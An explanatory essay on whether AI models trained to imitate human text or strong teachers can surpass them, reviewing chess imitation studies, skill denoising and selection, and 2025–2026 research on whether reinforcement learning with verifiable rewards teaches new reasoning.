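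A majority vote goes wrong when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of players capture a pawn and lose their queen as a result, while 40 per cent see the trap. An imitator at temperature 1 avoids the trap 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it takes the pawn every time and does worse than a player picked at random.

| Temperature | Best move, if players' mistakes differ | Best move, if 60 per cent share one mistake |
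|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A vote can therefore be more accurate on average than any individual voter, but it adds nothing to what the voters collectively know and discards what only a minority knows. A reader of Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* worried about this because common knowledge has often been wrong, and part of intelligence is getting beyond it.

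### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, a chess website where the average rating is about 1500. They trained models with 50 million connection weights on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They had no access to a board or the rules, and a model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three of its weaker levels.

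At a temperature of 0.001, two chess models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model's rating was nearer 1450, about 450 points above the best players in its training data. If Lichess ratings follow the Elo formula, it would score about 93 per cent against those players. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed the best players it was trained on. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its players at any temperature.

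Most of the gain came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish analyse 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move compared with sampling at temperature 1, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a key moment, and the low temperature removes many of those blunders.

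Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If so, 1500-rated players share weaknesses that a vote among them cannot remove.

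The older Maia models cast some doubt on this explanation. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) wanted a chess program that plays like a person of a chosen strength. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow band of ratings, from 1100 up to 1900. Each network plays the move it predicts a person in its band would be most likely to make, without calculating ahead. The Maia trained on 1100-rated players has a rating of about 1510 on Lichess. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every Maia plays above the range it was trained on because it acts like a committee, averaging out individual players' mistakes.

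"Every Maia" includes the models trained on games by players rated above 1500, so imitators of fairly good players can also transcend. Zhang and colleagues' third model was not given the board position, and its errors may have cancelled the benefit of the vote. With only three models, it is hard to separate the effect of these errors from the effect of diversity.

The Maias also show that a vote does not remove mistakes many people share. They still make many human-like blunders, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maias predicted people's large errors better than the other chess programs tested. A Maia predicts a blunder only when it rates that move the most likely, so these must be mistakes that many people at that level make. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by self-play, can go from random moves to superhuman strength in twelve million games, while training on the same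 number of human games brought the first Maia to the level of an average Lichess player.

There is some evidence for the same effect in language. Zhang and colleagues asked several language models, the largest with 7 billion connection weights, questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. But they caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Neither chess project showed a vote among the world's best players beating the best of them, the result that would matter most for whether there is a ceiling at the level of top experts.

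### Specialists who write about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors *skill denoising*. It also describes *skill selection*, in which the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would, and *skill generalization*, in which it answers questions that none of its sources could answer.

To test all three, they built an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and other things with made-up names, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs based on what they believed about this world. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to the experts'.

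Here the false beliefs were random, whereas real non-experts often share their misconceptions. Selection can work in that case because people tend to write about what they know. Imagine that a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of questions on cryptography, and that a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. On an even mixture of questions, each of them scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, an imitator at temperature 1 scores

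$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

on both subjects, and outperforms both people without any lowering of the temperature. The proof that perfect imitation earns only the average doesn't apply, because the lawyer and the cryptographer are no longer equally likely to have written any given passage. If they wrote equally about both subjects, the imitator would score 60 per cent. If each wrote mostly about the other's subject, it would score 42 per cent and lose to both.

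Abreu and colleagues proved a general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(a)$ for the expected score of $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ for the probability that $a$ wrote the text about it. For the imitator to beat both experts, it must be true that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

which means that whoever knows more about a question also tends to write more about it. In their test, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they strayed from their own areas.

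Cunningham names some subjects, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most may know the least. A model that imitates writers on astrology will answer questions about it as an astrologer would.

A user can strengthen selection with a prompt. If the lawyer in the example writes 99 per cent of the articles in law reviews, a prompt that looks like the opening of such an article raises the imitator's score on law from 78 to 89 per cent, still below the lawyer's own 90 per cent. So a prompt can bring the imitator close to the level of the best writer in the training text, but doesn't by itself raise it above that level.

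A prompt that claims expertise can also make a model imitate people who claim expertise but lack it. In a comment on the forum essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a reader speculated that a future model might produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem then unsolved, if the prompt announced a proof that people had verified extensively. But a model trained on text from that time would have seen such announcements mostly in fiction or from people whose proofs were wrong.

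Sometimes a model does perform better than its examples when prompted to. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learned from records of attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. When prompted with a higher score than any in the records, it could outperform the best attempt it had seen. This works only if the model has learned how the quality of an attempt varies with its score. Decision Transformer's records contained exact scores, which most human writing lacks.

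Selection combined with voting can therefore beat every individual on a broad test, because nobody is an expert in everything. It doesn't beat experts in their own subjects. In Cunningham's terms, it reaches the grade of the best single person but not the highest grade.

### Facts that nobody knew together

Suppose one writer knows who wrote a film's script, and another knows which award that scriptwriter won. Neither can say which award the film's scriptwriter won, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues used questions of this form to test generalization. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on the individual facts and on 80,000 combined facts for which one expert knew both halves.

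The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It correctly answered 34 per cent of questions about combined facts that no expert knew, whereas guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 per cent. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised the score to 37 per cent. The model scored over 60 per cent when it wrote down the connecting name before its answer.

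A result of 34 per cent is modest. Abreu and colleagues had argued that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that once there are enough combined examples, a rule for joining facts is simpler than memorising the examples. In their world, memorising 80,000 combinations takes more room than storing 54,500 single facts and one such rule, yet the model mostly failed to use the rule in a single step. Writing out the connecting name helped because it split a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which at least one expert could answer.

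Generalization of this kind can produce answers that no single person knows. It is still limited to what people know together, since the two writers could have found the answer by talking to each other, but they would have had to know that they should talk. The imaginary world contained about 65,000 combined facts that no expert knew, more than the number of single facts, and in the real world nobody could organise a conversation for every such combination.

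Cunningham's possible real-life example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both. He knew of no confirmed case, and admitted in 2023 that he had not found a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. His theoretical model explains how an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. If one person has learned the effect of one cause and another person the effect of a second, an imitator that learns from both can predict what happens when the two causes act together.

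A model may also go beyond everything people know if it learns a pattern in their records that they missed, as a model trained to predict Brahe's journal might. Cunningham knew of no clear example in a language model. The nearest precedent he cites is research from the 1950s onwards in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when both had only a few facts about each patient.

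Others see such models as a way of passing on what people already know. Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* quotes the psychologist Eunice Yiu, who in 2023 compared them to a new form of library or search engine and said that they struggled to innovate. Programmable Mutter similarly interprets the chess results as a way of extracting a group's knowledge. This view describes voting and selection well. It fits generalization less well, because a library that holds both facts about the film leaves its readers to connect them. Abreu and colleagues left out what they call "skill discovery", and their experiments do not show how far an imitator could go in finding facts that its sources' knowledge does not imply.

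### Stronger teachers than people

Human text also contains the work of machines. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of the many games people have posted online between two copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. To predict the next move in these games as well as possible, a language model would have to play chess as well as Stockfish does, even if a person typed the moves. A user could then write a heading for a game between two Stockfish engines, enter the moves so far, and play the move the model predicts.

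The essay claims only that the fact that humans wrote the internet does not rule this out. It leaves open whether any real network could learn to do it. One commenter objected that models trained on good chess games did not even reach human level without reinforcement learning.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, found that imitation can take a network much further than that if its teacher is strong enough. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million connection weights learned to predict them, and then played by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance. Stockfish examines many possible continuations before it moves,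 but the transformer didn't look ahead. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon led to positions that weren't in its training data, so it could not have succeeded by memorising.

The student's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The teacher, Stockfish with the same short thinking time per move, was rated 2713 against programs. A player 414 points behind would score about 8 per cent against it. The student also had some help from Stockfish, which chose among the student's best moves in completely won positions.

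Larger networks came closer to the teacher, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether even larger ones would match it. They think this kind of training is unlikely to take a network much beyond its teacher. Its ceiling is therefore near the level of the teacher, which need not be human. But a strong teacher has to exist first, and Stockfish gets its strength from search and the rules of chess. Imitating it can pass on a superhuman ability but doesn't explain how that ability first arose.

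A model learns chess much less well from ordinary text than from 15 billion estimates made for training. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that had learned chess from text. Its rating against programs was 1755, well below both the transformer and Stockfish. Its training text may have included games between engines, but it had not learned to play like them.

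### Breadth, speed and copies

A model can get more done than any one expert, even if it never gives a better answer than the best human expert. A commenter on the GPT-N essay called it trivial that a system as good as every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any particular person. For example, a patient with a rare disease, a legal problem and a letter in Portuguese could use one such system instead of finding three people.

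Speed is another advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It considered how the game might continue, much as its programmers did when they played, but far faster and more accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI could likewise learn general habits of reasoning from people and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes.

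A company can also run many copies of a model. If it runs 1,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person, they do 10,000 years of human work in a year. This is useful for work that divides into parts, such as reading every paper on a disease, but helps less when each step depends on the one before.

Copies can also repeat the same task. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Somebody then has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a computer program that must pass a test and hard for a theory of history. The attempts may also not be independent. A model that solves 1 per cent of problems may have a 1 per cent chance at each problem, or it may always solve the same 1 per cent and never solve the others. In the second case, extra copies solve no additional problems.

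These advantages can let imitators outperform any single person even if the quality of their answers stays fixed. Imitators might also discover things that nobody knows today. People have added to their shared knowledge by working at an ordinary human level for a long time, and many fast imitators could in principle do the same in less time. Premise 3 could therefore be true of the quality of each answer without limiting what the models achieve together to roughly human level.

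To use its speed on months of research, a model would have to imitate the work itself as well as its results. A published paper omits most of the failed attempts behind it, so a model trained on papers gets few examples of how researchers recover from them. Cunningham notes that in tasks with many steps, an imitator that makes a mistake its experts would not have made is then in a situation for which it has no examples, so further mistakes become more likely. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in 100 steps. The model has to learn to notice and correct these mistakes, but the finished texts of human experts contain few examples of that.

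## Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning that imitation did not?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own mistakes and learns from the results. Developers now use it to train models to reason at length before answering, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training teaches reasoning that imitation did not, premise 1 describes only the first stage of these models' learning, and the ceiling that follows from it need not apply to them. If the training only makes models more reliable at using abilities they already had, imitation still sets the limit, although that limit may be well above the level of an average writer.

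### One training step

This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, the most common being an algorithm called GRPO. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, one step goes as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts, often eight. It samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer.
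2. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group to get the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. A cap limits how much one step can gain by shifting a token's probability.

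If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

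Because the checker tests only the answer, an attempt can earn the reward with reasoning that no person would have written, or with bad reasoning and a lucky guess.

### The same loop in Go

The checker's verdict corresponds to the win in Go, and the problem corresponds to the opponent. A fixed list of problems is worse for training than a self-play opponent, because it does not get harder as the model improves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model for 20 passes through the same set of about 7,500 mathematics problems. The share of problems on which it got at least seven of eight attempts right rose from 16 to 64 per cent, and a model has little left to learn from such problems.

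Reinforcement learning for language models has a weaker counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's search, which at every move gave the network something better than its own first choice to learn from. A language model's repeated attempts at a problem are a crude search, but they all come from the model itself, and every token in an attempt gets the same reward, whether the step was good or bad. The model can also search within its written reasoning by trying an approach and abandoning it, but it has to judge for itself when to do so.

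Every game of Go also has a winner. Two programs that play at random produce one win per game, so the algorithm has something to reinforce from the start. A language model with random weights would write random tokens and almost never solve a problem. Yue and colleagues attribute the need for pretraining to the huge number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are as many 77-token texts as there are sequences of moves in a typical game of Go, roughly $10^{360}$. But the guaranteed winner matters at least as much, because a random player wins half its games against another random player no matter how many games are possible.

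Pretraining makes correct solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to reward. According to Yue and colleagues, it also confines the model, because nearly all its attempts resemble what it learned in pretraining, and those that stray far are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether training adds anything new, researchers compare a base model with its trained version and let both try each problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others,

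$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, that falls to 23 per cent.

Extra attempts raise a model's test score if it has some chance at every problem, but not if it always solves the same ones. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k at large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all. If reinforcement learning taught new reasoning, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses in hundreds of attempts. The base model should instead catch up as $k$ grows if training only moved probability towards solutions it could already produce.

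### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

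They also followed one 7-billion-weight model through training. On competition problems that it had not trained on, its reliability rose while its reach shrank:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning can shrink the range of problems a model can solve because the probabilities of the model's possible outputs have to add up to one. When training makes one successful approach more likely, it makes others less likely, including some that the model would have needed for a different problem.

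The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a run of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model missed only one of those. For two of the AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it tended to write itself.

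Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every value of $k$. In this comparison, imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve, and reinforcement learning did not. But DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show where the reasoning came from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the difference to the source of the attempts. A teacher or a search can supply solutions that the student would not have found, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning selects among the student's own.

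Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens what the model can already do, it breaks the link between imitation and average quality on which premise 3 depends. The base model in the table, which imitates by sampling from its learned probabilities, solves 10 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. If training could make each of its rare successes reliable, it would solve 69 per cent. After 450 steps it solved 28 per cent, still well below the supposed limit.

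### Lucky answers

One objection to pass@k is that a model may reach the right answer by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. The chance of at least one correct guess is 23 per cent in 256 attempts, 64 per cent in 1,024 and nearly 100 per cent in 8,192. A base model might benefit more from lucky guesses than one trained with reinforcement learning, because its wrong answers are more varied.

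Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by hand. On a test of school mathematics, they read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. For AIME, they first removed the problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning. That left 18 of the 30, and the base model still caught up. They could judge six of the hardest problems it solved, and five of those had a valid solution. The overall result was the same for programming, where a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the finding at a few hundred attempts, but it is a more serious problem for comparisons that use thousands.

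Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, raise a different objection, about the choice of tests. They argue that the base model catches up with the trained model only on tasks where it already does well when given many attempts. On one of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, the base model solved 96 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, so the trained model had few new ones left to solve.

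### Longer training

Perhaps 450 training steps are too few. In a 2025 project called ProRL, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer and took several measures to keep its attempts varied. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as the main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new reasoning, because the trained model improved on puzzles where its base model did poorly.

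*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested ProRL's models with up to thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388, the ProRL model alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. In a hard graph-colouring task, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, training raised the share of correct first attempts from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every question. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

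On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore seems to let a model solve some new problems, but it also makes the model lose the ability to solve more old ones. This comparison provides little evidence about models that have only imitated people, because ProRL started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

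*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces similar gains to two sources. Early in training, a small model mostly learned to format its answers as expected. When training continued for 2,000 steps, its accuracy also rose from 30 to 41 per cent under marking that did not penalise bad formatting. A separate check on a model of similar size looked at 29 school mathematics problems that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

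### One in a billion and never

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, because the function that turns its internal scores into probabilities always returns a positive number. Developers can still cut off the least likely tokens when the model generates text. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite text therefore has some probability under the base model, including a proof of any theorem. If "already in the base model" means having a probability above zero, the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is true of every possible result, so no experiment could refute it.

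In practice, a very small chance of solving a problem is equivalent to no chance. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. At a minute per attempt, a single copy would need about 1,900 years on average to solve it. A training run that made eight attempts at the problem in each of 2,000 steps would have about one chance in 60,000 of producing a success to reinforce. Tests also can't distinguish such a small chance from zero. If a model fails all 256 of its attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

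Training needs a route from a tiny probability of success to a large one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 35.5 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem once in a billion attempts. It would solve a two-step problem of the same kind 13 per cent of the time, often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12 per cent of the time. We could call this mere sharpening, since the model could already do every step, or a new ability, since it now solves problems that it would almost never have solved before.

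Partial credit can also help a model learn a task at which it rarely succeeds. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to write one particular string of text, which it did about 0.5 per cent of the time before training. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, but a reward based on how close the output was to the target raised the success rate to nearly 50 per cent.

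Sun and colleagues used partial credit on a much harder task. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, so a model could not have read any solutions in that language. Their starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because no attempt earned a reward. They then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and it began to produce occasional complete solutions. After that, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model still succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Then its success rate jumped, and it eventually solved every puzzle in the family.

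It is hard to describe this as choosing among solutions the model already produced, given 12,800 failures in a row. But the model began with general programming skill from imitation, and the researchers had to design a reward that led towards the solution. In a second set of tasks, about simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with new problems that were harder or that combined features they had met separately, but did badly when a problem needed an unconventional idea.

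### Combining known skills

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the model individual made-up functions that change strings of letters. For instance, $f$ might reverse a string and $g$ might double each letter, so applying $f$ and then $g$ to "cat" gives "ttaacc". After reinforcement learning on some combinations, the model could work out new ones, including chains longer than any in its training. The skill also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

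Yuan and colleagues found that the result depended on the training tasks. When reinforcement learning covered only the separate functions, the model became excellent at those but still failed to combine them. The choice of tasks also seems to matter for more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. This raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also helps with the separate skills, more than practice on separate skills helps with combined tasks.

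*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target from a list of numbers. For example, they can make 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with 2 × (5 + 7). The trained models could handle longer lists than they had seen in training and solutions with new structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

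*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems built for this question, gave more discouraging results. Training improved separate skills a lot but made no difference for some combinations of them, such as problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. New combinations of known steps do extend what a model can do, and they make up a large part of human mathematics. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces new kinds of step.

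### The dispute in 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to explain why the earlier results conflict. Chen and colleagues think pass@256 is biased against reinforcement learning. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, and its pass@256 is then almost exactly 100 per cent. More training on that problem cannot raise the score, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and so lower the score on other problems. Most training goes to problems of this kind. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

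They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Part of this turnover must be luck, since a model with a 0.2 per cent chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and penalised the wrong attempts so that the model could still learn from them. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

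Their full method, which builds on this idea, raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points on three of four tests and left pass@256 within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53 to 63 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. These results show that a model can become more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it can solve, but they are weaker evidence that the range grows.

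Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent. It also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When the model first imitated one worked solution per problem, later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The imitation stage can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics, and the original base models still caught up. Some of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts, since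 a test with 32 attempts would miss a base model that catches up only at 100.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) supports the sceptics with a controlled experiment. It used arithmetic with scrambled number names, so that a model could not rely on mathematics it had read. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. One model learned from examples only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and a third learned both methods but used them at random. All three got about 80 per cent right before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward model at about 50, while the model with both methods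 reached at least 95. That model had learned which method suits which problem, but neither of the others had invented the method it lacked.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a problem completely, training makes it do so more often, as Yue and colleagues found. If it has all the component skills but hardly ever combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that the model produces at least a few complete solutions. If it lacks a component skill, there is little for the reward to reinforce, and the model needs more examples first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every component skill but still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of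 worked examples combining the skills was enough for them to start learning.

This account fits most of the evidence, including the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, where partial credit took the place of the worked examples. It does not settle how far developers could get by repeating the process, with each round of training enabling the model to solve harder problems. Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, narrow sets of problems and fairly short training, so they are a poor guide to the largest models. But they do show that reinforcement learning does more than pick out answers the model already gave, and that it needs a good supply of successes to build on.

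### Tasks that a model sets itself

A supply of problems at the right level would make this training more like self-play. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code, so no person has to supply the problems or the answers. The model is rewarded for solving tasks correctly and for setting tasks that it sometimes fails. If it solves a task in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the reward for setting that task is $1-s$, except that a task it never solves gets no reward. For a task it solves one time in eight, the reward is 0.875.

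A model can set tasks that are harder than any it can solve. For example, it can choose two primes, multiply them, and set the product as a factoring problem whose answer is already known. But the solver learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.

The need for a checker is a tighter limit. Running a program shows what it outputs, but no such procedure can check a legal argument or a theory of history. R-Zero, another system from 2025, avoids the need for a checker by treating the solver's most common answer as correct. But when most attempts share a mistake, the training reinforces it.

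When a model writes its own exercises, its habits also limit what it practises. It may produce many variations on a few themes that are suitably difficult but not very useful. In Go, by contrast, the rules and the opponent force a player to deal with every weakness that costs games. Absolute Zero needs no human problems, but it started from models that had been through ordinary pretraining, so it shows what can happen after imitation, not what could replace it.

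### Experience or imitation first

Richard Sutton doubts that imitation is the right foundation for AI. In a 2025 talk in Singapore, he showed a video of a baby exploring its toys and argued that people create new knowledge through experience and that language models trained on human text cannot. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he thinks that AI needs data from experience rather than a fixed store of text. This continues the argument of his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises that lesson as the claim that the biggest advances came from machines that improved themselves with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge. The lesson applies to imitation because training on human text builds in a vast amount of human knowledge.

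David Silver and Richard Sutton also argue that a model trained to imitate human thought inherits its errors. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by testing predictions against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of an AI's actions. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tastes supplies new information, while an expert who approves the recipe in advance relies on what people already believe. They suggest that a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

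Checkable rewards only partly meet this demand. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people usually chose the problem and wrote the tests. The model is also scored at the end of a single attempt, without the long-running interaction with an environment that Silver and Sutton have in mind. Despite their scepticism, Yue and colleagues also recommend more interaction, and suggest that models might find new ways of reasoning if they could act, see what happens and try again.

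Imitation is a practical starting point because reinforcement learning on language hardly works without it. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, some training runs failed to improve when reinforcement learning started very early in pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning also increased the later gains from reinforcement learning on hard problems more than making the model four times larger did. Silver and Sutton's own example, DeepMind's formal mathematics program AlphaProof, also started with human data. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

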